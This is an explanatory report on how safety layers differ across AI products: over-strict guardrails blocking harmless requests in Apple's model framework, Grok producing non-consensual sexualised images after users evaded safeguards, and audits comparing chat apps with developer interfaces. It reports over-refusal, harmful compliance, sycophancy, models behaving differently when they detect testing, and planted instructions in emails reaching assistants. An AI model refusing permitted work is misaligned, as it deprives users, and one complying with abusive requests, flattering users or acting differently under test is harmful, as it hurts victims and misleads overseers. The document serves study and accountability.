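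The same release, 26.4, contained the repair for RSAC's attack. A stricter defence often stops more harmless requests too, so the repair might have caused the refusals. But an update contains many changes, so the timing alone doesn't establish the cause. The complaints about 26.4 were about refusals by the model. *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* contains complaints about blocks by the filter, which began around iOS 26.5. Apple may have changed the model and the filter at different times, for different reasons.

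#### Did the finished version of iOS 27 help?

The forum threads do not show whether the finished version of iOS 27 fixed the health summaries. The best evidence that some problems continued is a late, undated post in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*. The poster used Apple's server model on iOS 27 to analyse songs and got frequent guardrail blocks. Identical requests sometimes passed and sometimes failed. The poster does not say whether this was a test version of iOS 27, and the health app uses a different model. The limit on structured output is better supported, because the snooker developer cites it from Apple's documentation for the framework.

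Forum reports show that a problem exists but don't establish how common it is. A developer whose app works has no reason to post, and the rates of 30% and 50% each come from one person's tests of one app. To measure the overall rate, someone would have to run a fixed set of harmless requests on each version, as researchers have done for models that read retrieved documents. Apple could do this most easily. Its engineers asked developers for examples of false blocks to find gaps in the company's own tests, which suggests that those tests had missed some ordinary uses. Staff have written in the forum's *Foundation Models* section that they can hardly act on a complaint without a transcript of the session. Developers whose apps handle health data or diaries may have no right to share the most useful transcripts.

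Corrections to the filters, like faults in them, reach every app. The question about France's capital failed on the third test version of iOS 26 and worked on the fourth, without any change by the developer. While waiting for a correction, some developers have sent the affected requests to a model they supply themselves. Apple's filters do not check models outside its framework, so blocking too much can leave users with less protection than a milder filter would.

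### What developers owe Apple and what Apple keeps

Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* reproduces the terms that developers accept when they use the framework. Developers must follow Apple's Acceptable Use Requirements, separate rules on what the model may be used for, and maintain "reasonable guardrails" that support those rules. They therefore cannot leave safety entirely to Apple's filters. The clause does not define "reasonable", so Apple can decide whether an app's guardrails were adequate after something has gone wrong.

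Developers who customise the model take on more duties. They can train an adapter (add-on weights) to make the model better at one task. In its agreement for enterprise developers, Apple (2025) defines an adapter as serving a purpose that the Acceptable Use Requirements permit, so the rules on use extend to customised versions. Developers must also keep each adapter compatible with the current model, or the app may stop working with the current operating system.

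The rules changed again in June 2026, when Apple grouped its AI terms together and updated the requirements for the framework, according to AppleMagazine. Some limits are still unclear to developers. In *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, a developer wanted to build a Mac app on a command-line tool that Apple supplies for its models. The tool's legal notice forbids programs from using the models "except as expressly permitted", and the developer asked whether the tool's having a feature for such use counted as permission.

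Apple keeps control of the model, the filters and the timing of updates. Its usage terms for the public let it change, suspend or remove any of its AI features without notice, and disclaim liability for doing so. This disclaimer covers the loss of a feature, not harm from a bad answer. The law, including the EU's rules on defective components, determines whether Apple could pass responsibility for such harm to developers by contract.

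In its 2025 talk, Apple told developers that they are "still responsible" for the experience in their apps. This is fair for choices the developer makes, such as letting strangers' text into the instructions. It is harder to defend for the health summaries, which stopped working although the developer had changed nothing. Apple also advised developers to keep a set of test requests and rerun it when Apple updates the model. The tests would reveal a new refusal early, but only Apple could remove it, and until it did, complaints would go to the app's maker, as they did for Spatial Agents.

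### Siri AI and the features Apple is holding back

Siri AI has much wider access than a single app. Apple (2026) said when introducing it in June that it could find information in a user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about whatever was on the screen, and act in several apps. It can also search other companies' apps if the developers add their content to Spotlight, the device's search index. Software called the system orchestrator sends each request, with the personal information needed, to a suitable model on the device or a server.

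Apple's main assurance is about its own access to this data. Federighi told MacRumors (2026) that a user's data stays on the phone and under the user's control, and that "Apple doesn't get to know any of this stuff". For larger requests, some data goes to Private Cloud Compute, where Apple says outside experts can check that nobody stores it. These protections are valuable against snooping by Apple or a breach of its servers, but they don't stop an instruction hidden in a stranger's email, which could reach Siri AI just as it reaches Copilot. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) notes that the assistant needs deep access to data that Apple had walled off for years.

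Users have limited ways to opt out. MacRumors reports that macOS 27 no longer has a single switch to turn off all of Apple's AI features, and that an independent programmer released a tool that removes them.

Siri AI reached the public as a beta, and iOS 27.2 added more languages on 26 October 2026. According to Faisal, Apple began switching it on in eight of its own apps, including Mail, Messages, Photos and Safari, on 23 November. Other companies could so far test their Siri actions only internally. Siri AI is not available on iPhones or iPads in the EU, or anywhere in China. Reports disagree about when Siri will be able to carry out longer tasks in Apple's apps. Faisal expects this in December with iOS 27.3. AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) gives the later date in its headline but adds that people testing iOS 27.3 can already use Siri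 for some tasks.

Apple has held back greater autonomy for longer. On 3 November, AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026) reported that John Ternus, the chief executive, wants Siri AI to offer agentic tools, but only once Apple is sure that users understand the risks. MacDailyNews' *Apple explores agentic AI for Siri so it can finish tasks* (2026), citing Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, describes an assistant that would remember a goal and keep working on it without a new command for each step. Job listings that Faisal cites also mention browsing the web, writing code and directing other agents.

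Apple has delayed such an assistant but still intends to build it. Six days after the AppleInsider report, Chawake (2026) wrote in *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast* that Ternus was pressing engineers to speed up and that the product could arrive as early as 2027. Faisal, summarizing Gurman's reporting, gives late 2027 as the earliest date. Both reports can be true, since Ternus can want the assistant soon and also want it to be safe, but these aims will conflict if the security work takes longer than the rest.

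Waiting helps while planted instructions remain an unsolved problem. An assistant that works for hours without supervision reads more outside text and has more chances to act on it before anyone notices. Making sure users understand the risks is a weaker safeguard, because someone who knows that an email can contain hidden instructions still can't see them, and has delegated the task to avoid checking each step. Apple could reduce the danger more by limiting which actions Siri may take without asking.

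## Grok's image limits on X, in its app and on the web

In January 2026, people were using the chatbot Grok to make sexualised deepfakes (AI-made images that appear to show real people), including some of children. Apple changes its filters for every app at once, but the companies behind Grok put their main restrictions on one product first, while the same image model kept working in the others.

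### One image model on three consumer surfaces

xAI develops Grok, and X Corp. runs X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Elon Musk controls both. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026), in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA*, identified three ways for consumers to reach the model. The @Grok account, which xAI runs, replies inside conversations on X, where anyone reading can see the image. Grok on X, which X Corp. provides, is a chat window within the network. The standalone app and website belong to xAI and work without X. Images from the chat window, the app and the website stay private unless the user shares them.

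X, the Grok app and the Grok website had all used an image system called Grok Imagine since July 2025. It was better than its predecessor at keeping a person's face recognisable in an edited picture. On 23 or 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. The button sent users to the Grok website, which made the edit, and they could then post the result on X.

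Over the next few days, users got the @Grok account to produce sexualised images of identifiable women and children. The companies say they learned of the problem on 28 December, and that users had got around the safeguards with innocuous-sounding words. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) dates the editing feature to about 29 December, but the Canadian date fits better because the companies were already responding by then.

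xAI had assessed the privacy risks of Grok in general but not those of the @Grok account, which it considered only "an alternative means of access" to existing services. The commissioner disagreed, because @Grok publishes what it makes. The same model can do much more harm on a surface that shows its output to strangers.

### How many images Grok made

The most detailed estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group. According to PPC Land, it sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, of which 101 probably showed minors. Scaling up gives:

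- 4.6 million × 12,995 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 3 million sexualised images
- 4.6 million × 101 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children

If the sample was random, the second figure has a sampling error of about a fifth either way, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The first figure has a much smaller sampling error, but it depends on what counts as sexualised, and nobody can tell from a picture whether the person shown agreed to it. The estimate also leaves out images that users made in the app or on the website and kept private.

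News organisations published lower figures of 1.8 million sexualised images by 8 January and more than 6,000 an hour. The estimate of three million in 11 days works out to about 11,000 an hour. The Canadian commissioner did not choose between the estimates, but noted that the companies had not denied such images existed.

X Corp. told the commissioner that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users. xAI could not give a comparable figure for the standalone service because it had no reliable way to count.

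### What each restriction covered

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Where it applied | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Filter on requests for sexualised images of minors | Grok inside X and the website, according to xAI | Make sexualised images of adults |
| 8–9 January | Paid subscription for images, and a block on sexualised images of identifiable people | The @Grok account | Use the chat window on X, the app or the website |
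| 14 January | The same block, for subscribers too | All three surfaces, according to xAI | Make such images in the app and on the website |
| 20 January | Tighter filters on nudity and edits of real people | Grok inside X and the website, according to xAI | Make a sexualised video of a real person, as a test on 9 March showed |
| By June | Paid subscription for the Imagine tab | The app and website | Make a limited number of images in the chat tab without paying |

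Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January that the standalone app still made images for free. The "Edit Image" button also led to the website, so users could avoid the limit on @Grok without meaning to. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) quoted victims and lawmakers who called the paid-subscription rule "insulting" and "not effective". Requiring a subscription makes abusers easier to identify, but the images they create are still harmful.

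The limits reduced the problem on X. AI Forensics, a European non-profit organisation, examined more than 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January and found that over half showed people in minimal clothing. Its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* reports that the share was below 10% by 13–14 January. Most of that fall must have come before X announced its new block on 14 January, so the limits of 8 January are a likelier cause. AI Forensics also found that the website and app would make far more explicit images than Grok did on X.

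xAI told the Canadian commissioner that on 14 January it had extended its block to X, the Grok app and the website. But Futurism lists reports by Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge that the app and website were still producing sexualised images of real people on 15 January. The block may not have reached them yet, or it may have been too weak. Desmarais (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that AI Forensics could still get around the restrictions on 19 January, through the website and Grok Imagine. Desmarais asked xAI for comment and received an automatic reply that said "legacy media lies".

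Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a more systematic test, in which nine reporters made requests after X had announced its curbs. According to Malwarebytes, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round (82%) and 29 of 43 in the second (67%), even when reporters said that the subjects had not consented. With so few requests, chance could explain the drop. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical requests, so a company could prevent much of this with the technology of the time. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* noted that Grok's public account was no longer producing such images in the same large numbers, but the chatbot still complied with requests.

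On 6 March, lawyers for X and xAI categorically denied that the website or either form of Grok on X could make intimate images of real people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. Three days later, Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online abuse, used Grok to make a sexualised video from a real person's photograph. The companies admitted in court that they had not tested requests that specified a child's age, because such tests would be illegal. That is a real obstacle, but without the tests they could not support a categorical denial.

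In June, Wired found dozens of highly sexualised deepfakes through public links to the Grok website, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. X told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations" by about half, but did not give the starting number. xAI gave no figures on how well its measures worked on the standalone service.

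### Limits in a product and limits in the model

The paid-subscription rule was part of the software that handled requests to the @Grok account, so it could not affect requests from the app or website. A shared filter or further safety tuning would have covered X, the app and the website.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 people make abusive images through @Grok and 40 through the website. A limit that stops 90% of those using @Grok leaves 6 there and 40 on the website, 46 in total. If half of the 54 it stopped switch to the website, 73 people still succeed. A filter that stops only 70% but covers both @Grok and the website leaves 30, and switching doesn't help anyone get past it.

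However, products that share the same limits also share the gaps in them. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a later test in which a reporter used pictures of himself. Grok made sexualised versions in the app, in the chat window on X and on the website, so any protection women had by then did not extend to men in any of the three.

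In early January, Grok's stronger limits covered too few of the places where people could use it. By March, xAI said that its filters covered both X and the website, but they still let some abusive requests through. Applying those filters everywhere sooner would have helped, but it would not have been enough.

xAI also sells access to Grok through a developer interface. The measures it listed for the Canadian commissioner name the three consumer surfaces but not this one, so it is unclear whether other companies' apps had the same protection.

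### Why a company might still limit one surface

The best reason for putting a feature behind a subscription is that a programmer can do it in hours, without waiting for a retrained model. Starting with @Grok also made sense because it published images where victims and their friends could see them.

This can justify a gap of a day or two. X and xAI started their crisis response on 28 December and took over ten days to introduce the main technical limits on @Grok. By their own account, they took another six days to extend the same measures to the other surfaces. Since the measures already existed, the companies were probably not waiting for a retrained model.

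Products also have different audiences, so a company might allow sexual images of fictional adults in an app for verified adults but not on a social network that teenagers use. xAI offered a "spicy mode" for adult content in its image generator. But sexual images of real people made without their consent harm those people whichever product the abuser uses, so a different audience is no reason to allow them in the app. A company could apply one minimum standard everywhere and add stricter rules for particular products.

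National laws also differ, and a company may prefer to block a feature only where it is illegal. That works badly for images of people, because a user in one country can make an image of someone in another. The Dutch ban, for instance, protects people who live in the Netherlands, wherever the user is. Offlimits (2026) argues that xAI therefore cannot offer the feature anywhere, since Grok doesn't check where the people in the pictures live. The court did not explicitly order a worldwide ban, but xAI would have difficulty complying without one.

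### Whom the authorities held to account

| Authority | Company | Law | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the British communications regulator | X's Irish company | Online Safety Act | Investigation open in mid-October |
| European Commission | X | Digital Services Act | Investigation open |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | X Corp. and xAI | Federal privacy law (PIPEDA) | Found both in breach |
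| Amsterdam District Court | xAI, X Corp. and X's Irish company | EU data protection law and Dutch civil law | Temporary ban, with daily fines for breaches |
| California's attorney general | xAI | State law | No published finding known |
| City of Baltimore | xAI | Consumer protection law | No published ruling known |

Britain's Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with each other, so Ofcom was able to investigate X, starting on 12 January. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. A private exchange with a chatbot falls outside most of the Act unless the chatbot searches the web or produces pornography, and for pornography the Act requires only age checks. Britain's data protection authority was able to investigate both X, which spread the images, and the company whose model made them.

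In October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. The case could end in a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry into whether X had assessed and reduced these risks before adding Grok's functions. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and argued that X should have included it either as part of its own service or as a related system. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could leave a risky feature out of its assessment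 because a sister company runs it. The case was still open on 3 December, the day after an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

Canada's privacy law applies to any organisation that handles personal information commercially, which made it easier to reach both X and xAI. The companies argued that the users who typed the requests were responsible. The privacy commissioner replied that X and xAI had built, hosted and offered the tool, and in June found that both had broken the law. The companies agreed to audits and regular reports but refused to suspend Grok Imagine. The commissioner cannot force them to, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

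American authorities mostly pursued xAI. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, and on 23 January 35 state attorneys general called on the company to stop Grok from making such images. Baltimore sued in March, as did three teenagers from Tennessee whose pictures a Grok user had altered.

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted fastest, blocking Grok in January. All three restored access within about three weeks. Malaysia and the Philippines did so after the companies had added or promised safeguards, but Offlimits' test in March suggests that those safeguards were still inadequate.

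The Amsterdam court dealt most directly with the division between the companies. In March it prohibited xAI from making sexualised images of Dutch residents without their explicit consent, and prohibited X Corp. and X's Irish company from offering Grok on X while Grok broke that rule. Each company faces fines of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. The European Audiovisual Observatory says the judges acted because they had "justified doubt" about the companies' safeguards. The order is temporary and does not finally settle liability, but it gives X a financial reason to check xAI's model for itself.

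## The same model tested in its chat app and through its developer interface

Researchers usually test a model's safety through its developer interface, where a program can send thousands of requests cheaply and record every answer. Most people use the model in a chat app, where the company adds hidden instructions and may also add guardrails or let the model search the web or remember earlier conversations. A request through the developer interface normally lacks these unless the developer supplies them. The company may also run a different version of the model in each place.

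Grok's limits were uneven because of decisions its makers announced. Other differences between an app and a developer interface are harder to see. Six studies published in 2026 tried to measure them by testing both.

### Is the app more cautious?

The app might refuse more than the developer interface because the general public uses it. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Dual Standards*. In October 2025 they put 100 sensitive statements about subjects such as religion, politics, sexuality and crime to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through each interface. They then asked another model, GPT-4o, which answers had been moderated, meaning that the system had held something back. GPT-4o classed 18% of each app's answers as moderated, compared with 9% for Gemini and 13% for GPT-5 through the developer interface.

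With only 100 statements, chance could easily explain the gap for GPT-5 and might explain the one for Gemini. GPT-4o matched the human annotators on fewer than half of the judgements about what counted as moderation, and a second AI judge, Claude Haiku, matched them on only 14% of those about ChatGPT. A separate classifier rated 82% of the app answers as moderated, compared with 58% of the developer-interface answers. That gap is too large to be chance, so the app answers probably were more cautious, but the classifier's rates differ so much from GPT-4o's that the size of the difference is unknown.

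The comparison was also not quite like for like. The researchers gave both systems the same introductory sentence, but supplied it as hidden instructions through the developer interface and typed it into the message in the app. They couldn't remove the app's own hidden instructions. (They had planned to use Gemini as a judge too, but it blocked every request to assess the answers, which was itself a false refusal.)

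Results from longer conversations were less clear-cut. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They wrote 14 opening messages, on subjects such as secret control of the weather, and had another AI model play the user for 20 turns. They ran each one with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, on the ChatGPT website and through the developer interface, which made 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. Two research assistants graded each reply for the presence and strength of harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

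GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the developer interface as in the app, and the app referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour in the app, but the gap was smaller.

This reversal would mislead anyone who measured progress through the developer interface. In the app, GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was three times as intense as GPT-5's. Through the developer interface, GPT-4o's score was nearly twice as high as in the app and GPT-5's was lower, so the ratio must have been around six or more. They would correctly conclude that GPT-5 was better, but would think the improvement was about twice as large as it was for ChatGPT's users.

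Kirgis and colleagues used OpenRouter, a broker that passes requests on to model makers, to test two versions that OpenAI's documentation says match the models in the app. They relied on the documentation because they could not check this themselves. When they retested one version two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed, although its name was the same. A change that large could hide the difference between app and developer interface if a team tested them at different times. The two graders' overall scores agreed only moderately (correlation 0.52), but the main results were the same with either grader.

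### Asking whether someone is safe

A model can also fail to protect someone by leaving something out. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, gave four companies' models a distressed account of an argument that ended with the speaker being pushed down the stairs and hurt. They presented it as a recording through the developer interface, aloud in the voice app, and typed in the text app. They collected 30 replies from each model in each setting and counted how many told the person to get medical care and how many asked whether they were safe or hurt.

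| Model | Told the person to get medical care: developer interface, voice app, text app | Asked whether the person was safe or hurt: developer interface, voice app, text app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30, 25, 30 | 0, 22, 23 |
| Gemini | 30, 25, 30 | 0, 8, 28 |
| GPT | 30, 21, 30 | 0, 15, 4 |
| Grok | 30, 10, 30 | 0, 4, 0 |

Through the developer interface, no model asked about the person's safety, but every reply recommended medical care. The voice apps often didn't recommend it. Whether the developer interface was safer than the app therefore depends on which protection is measured. Shorter spoken answers don't fully explain the missing medical advice, because GPT's typical voice reply was about as long as its text reply (113 words versus 118).

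The totals are less useful for comparing the same model in the app and the developer interface, because three of the four companies supplied different models in the two. For Gemini, for instance, the team used 3.1 Flash-Lite through the developer interface and 3.5 Flash in the app. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same name in both, but Anthropic's developer interface did not accept sound, so there the model received a transcript with measurements of the speaker's voice. The researchers tested GPT in a ChatGPT mode meant for carrying out tasks, not in the ordinary chat. A length limit also cut off eight of GPT's 30 replies through the developer interface, which may have removed questions about safety, since these often come at the end.

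Claude's result is still striking, since it went from no questions in 30 replies to more than 20. Its app probably has hidden instructions that encourage it to keep a conversation going, though the study can't confirm this. The comparison used only one story in one language. If the pattern holds more widely, a company building a support service on one of these models can't assume the service will ask questions as the maker's own app does. The company would have to write that behaviour into its own instructions and test for it.

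### Ordinary questions and web search

In the most careful comparison, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine sets of standard test questions, five times each, between March and May 2026. They sent each question to the app and the developer interface within seconds of each other, which reduced the risk of an update in between. They used a fresh browser for each run, switched off memory, and turned off web search where they could.

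Scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the developer interface than through the chat app, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. Answers were also slightly more consistent through the developer interface. But the gap varied greatly among the 63 combinations of system and question set. The developer interface scored clearly higher in 40 of them and the app in two. In the other 21, the difference could have been due to chance.

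The largest average gap was on sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. In this test, the model reads someone's account of a personal conflict and then a version with the moral roles reversed. If it sides with the writer both times, it is agreeing with whoever is speaking. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 27% of pairs through the developer interface and 56% in the app. The developer-interface figure therefore greatly understates how often the app's users get uncritical support.

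Wang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour through the developer interface by adding texts that circulate online as the apps' hidden instructions. This made the answers about as inconsistent as the apps' but barely changed the average gap in accuracy, from 6.5 points to 6.4. These figures are larger than the 3.4 above because they ignore whether the app or the developer interface was more accurate. Changing the settings that control randomness made no significant difference either. The circulating texts may be old or incomplete, so the real hidden instructions could still explain the gap. The researchers say their central limitation is that the companies might have been running different models under matching names.

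Web search further complicates the comparison. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT and through the developer interface, with search on and off in each. The study ran 401 multiple-choice questions three times in each of the four settings, for 4,812 answers. About half the questions came from BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes, and the rest from SafetyBench, which tests its knowledge of safe behaviour.

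| Questions | Search | Correct in the app | Correct through the developer interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 79.1% | 81.9% |
| BBQ | On | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 85.9% | 88.5% |
| SafetyBench | On | 84.4% | 80.6% |

Search lowered every score. On SafetyBench, the developer interface was more accurate than the app with search off, but less accurate with search on. Only 4% of the web pages they cited on each set of questions appeared in both.

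The gaps are small. The paper confuses odds with probability when it describes the app's SafetyBench answers without search as roughly half as likely to be correct, because the accuracy rates were 85.9% and 88.5%. Encarnación and colleagues also warn that a guardrail is useless if people can get past it by asking again, but their evidence is thin, because the model declined to answer only six times in the whole study.

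The researchers didn't change the app's hidden instructions because they wanted to test each product as people receive it. Their study can therefore show consumers which product is more accurate, but not why.

The two studies ran only one test in common, BBQ questions given to GPT-5.3 Instant with search off, and they disagree on whether the app or the developer interface scored higher. Wang and colleagues found that the app scored 93.9% and the developer interface 91.5%, while Encarnación and colleagues found that the app scored 2.8 points lower, a gap that could just about be chance. One team used paid business accounts and the other used ChatGPT without logging in. They also drew different samples of questions, and both used a developer-interface name ending in "latest", which OpenAI can point at a newer version at any time. Any of these might explain the disagreement. Because even the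 direction of the difference is uncertain, it is hard to correct a developer-interface score by subtracting a few points.

### Which layer protects the user

Most of those questions were harmless, so they show little about how a product responds to someone determined to misuse it. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested this on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in May and June 2026. They chose ten harmful outputs from six categories in a Canadian online safety bill, including hatred, terrorism, the bullying of children and encouraging a child to self-harm. An AI model played a persistent user who began with something harmless and worked towards the harmful request over up to 20 turns. It made three attempts at each output in English and three in French, for a total of 60 per system.

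Another AI model judged the replies. An attempt counted as a success if the chatbot did not refuse and the judge rated the reply at least 4 out of 5 for both how convincing and how specific it was. Of the 420 attempts, 145 (35%) succeeded.

| Product | Successes through the developer interface | Successes in the app | Main source of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1 of 60 (2%) | 4 of 60 (7%) | Safety tuning in the model |
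| Meta AI | None offered | 3 of 60 (5%) | A filter in the app |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 60 (62%) | 23 of 60 (38%) | Unclear, because the app used other models |
| Gemini | 37 of 60 (62%) | 40 of 60 (67%) | Little in either layer |

Claude and Meta AI resisted about equally well in their apps, but Claude's resistance came from the model, while Meta AI's came from a filter that stopped 87% of the conversations. Other companies that build on Claude's model therefore get its resistance too. If Meta offered its model to developers without the filter, those developers' users might have much less protection, and nobody could predict how much less by testing Meta's app.

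Meta's filter mostly reacted to the harmless opening messages, before the simulated user had asked for anything dangerous. Its low success rate therefore came partly from ending conversations that might have been innocent. Steel and colleagues did not measure false refusals, arguing that competition corrects excessive caution because frustrated users leave. That may be true of a chatbot with close rivals, but it is less true of a model built into a phone, as developers of apps on Apple's framework have found.

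ChatGPT is the only product whose app did clearly better than its developer interface, but the difference may come from the models, the app's safeguards or both. The auditors tested GPT-5.3-chat through the developer interface, while the app mostly used the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the stronger GPT-5.5. Like Kirgis and colleagues, the auditors reached the developer interface through the broker OpenRouter, whose choice of server could also have affected the results.

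Every app for which the auditors report results in this category sometimes helped people look for ways to make intimate images of someone without consent, the same harm that Grok caused. The auditors asked only for help finding tools, not for the images themselves. ChatGPT's app helped in all six attempts, Claude's in four and Meta's in two. Those four were Claude's only failures in the app, so a product with an overall failure rate of 7% can still fail most of the time in one category.

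A new release can also raise some risks while lowering others. Google updated the Gemini model during the audit, so the team ran the developer-interface tests on both versions. The overall success rate barely changed, from 58% to 62%. But attempts to get help with encouraging self-harm fell from 10 successes in 12 to 4 in 12, while those about bullying children rose from 1 in 6 to 6 in 6. The samples are small, though the second change is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with the same version, repeated attempts at the same target had mixed results in 27% of cases, with at least one success and one failure.

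In a policy memo on the audit, Steel and colleagues call the developer interface "a thin, permissive floor that everything downstream inherits". This describes ChatGPT better than Claude, whose developer interface was among the most resistant systems they tested. The metaphor is still useful because integrators start from whatever the developer interface provides, and any further protection for their users depends on what each integrator adds.

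### A dispute over election answers

In October 2026, the difference between the two interfaces became part of an argument about whether a test was fair. Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit group, had commissioned research on the answers AI products were giving voters before the American midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that the researchers analysed 151,872 answers from seven products, covering 63 closely fought races.

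According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the October answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. 5.9% of answers contained a mistake that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About one in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

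Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had found similar results on the web, as McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because a model's training data ends on a certain date and the model has to look up any deadline that changed later. Anthropic had tested whether election questions prompted Claude to search the web, using more than 600 versions of about 200 questions. Through the developer interface, a model normally has no search tool unless the developer turns one on. Without one, it would answer from its training data, so outdated deadlines would be an expected mistake.

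But if the testers are right that the web interface gave similar results, missing search can't explain most of Claude's errors. An error rate that combines the two interfaces can't settle the matter. Someone would need to ask both the same questions in the same week, then publish separate results for each with a record of when Claude searched.

Meta made a similar objection to an earlier election test. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* quotes Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts calling the analysis "meaningless" because it tested Llama 2, a model for developers, through the developer interface. Roberts said that when Meta gave the same questions to Meta AI, the product the public would use, it mostly directed people to official sources.

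That is a fair defence of Meta AI, but it doesn't cover the apps that other companies built with Llama 2, whose users might also ask about elections. When Proof News asked what Meta told those companies about such questions, Roberts pointed to a general guide to responsible use. A test through the developer interface is poor evidence of how the maker's own app behaves and better evidence of how other companies' products behave, especially if their developers add little to the model. Testers should therefore say which they are trying to describe.

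### What the companies' own tests add

Model makers can avoid some of these problems, since they know which model each product uses and can switch its safeguards on and off. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer models through a developer interface and found that seven published numerical safety results and six compared one version with another.

Even a company's own results may not predict what happens after release. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that testers often write artificial requests or choose ones likely to cause failures, so the results don't show how often a problem will arise in normal use. It also reports that models sometimes work out that they are being tested and behave differently. OpenAI tries to address these problems by imitating real use of a new model as closely as possible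 before releasing it.

This should help a company find new faults before its users do. It would be less useful for settling disputes like the one over Claude. Outsiders lack the hidden instructions and filters needed to repeat the work, so they would have to trust the company's account of how closely the simulation matched the product.

### Matching a safety test to the system in use

In all these comparisons, nobody outside the companies could be sure what they were testing. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them for others. None of the providers published enough for an outsider to connect a safety test to the system answering users.

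The review describes three records that would make this possible. The safety report would have to name the exact version tested, not just a product family such as "GPT-5". The system would have to give an identifier with its answers, so that users could see which version produced them. The provider would have to say which changes lead it to test again or limit its claims from earlier tests.

Suppose a report says that version A refused 98% of harmful requests. A hospital that uses the model could check that the model's answers still carry the label A. If the label changed to B, the hospital would know that the 98% might no longer apply. It could then check the third record to see whether the company had repeated the test for B or considered the change too small to matter. At present, the hospital might see the same product name for both versions and have no reason to ask whether the model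 had changed.

Companies already have parts of this system. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine companies they studied used dated or numbered versions, but only five documented how to request a fixed version, and only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind it several times. Developers' apps get the improvements without any work, but test results for "deepseek-chat" become outdated each time the model is replaced.

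The identifier would need to cover the whole served system, not only the model, and the app and developer interface would need separate ones. A company can change its filters, its hidden instructions or the way it chooses between models without changing the weights, and the Canadian audit suggests that a filter can matter as much as safety tuning. Abraham and Bucknall therefore count an undisclosed change to a filter as a silent update.

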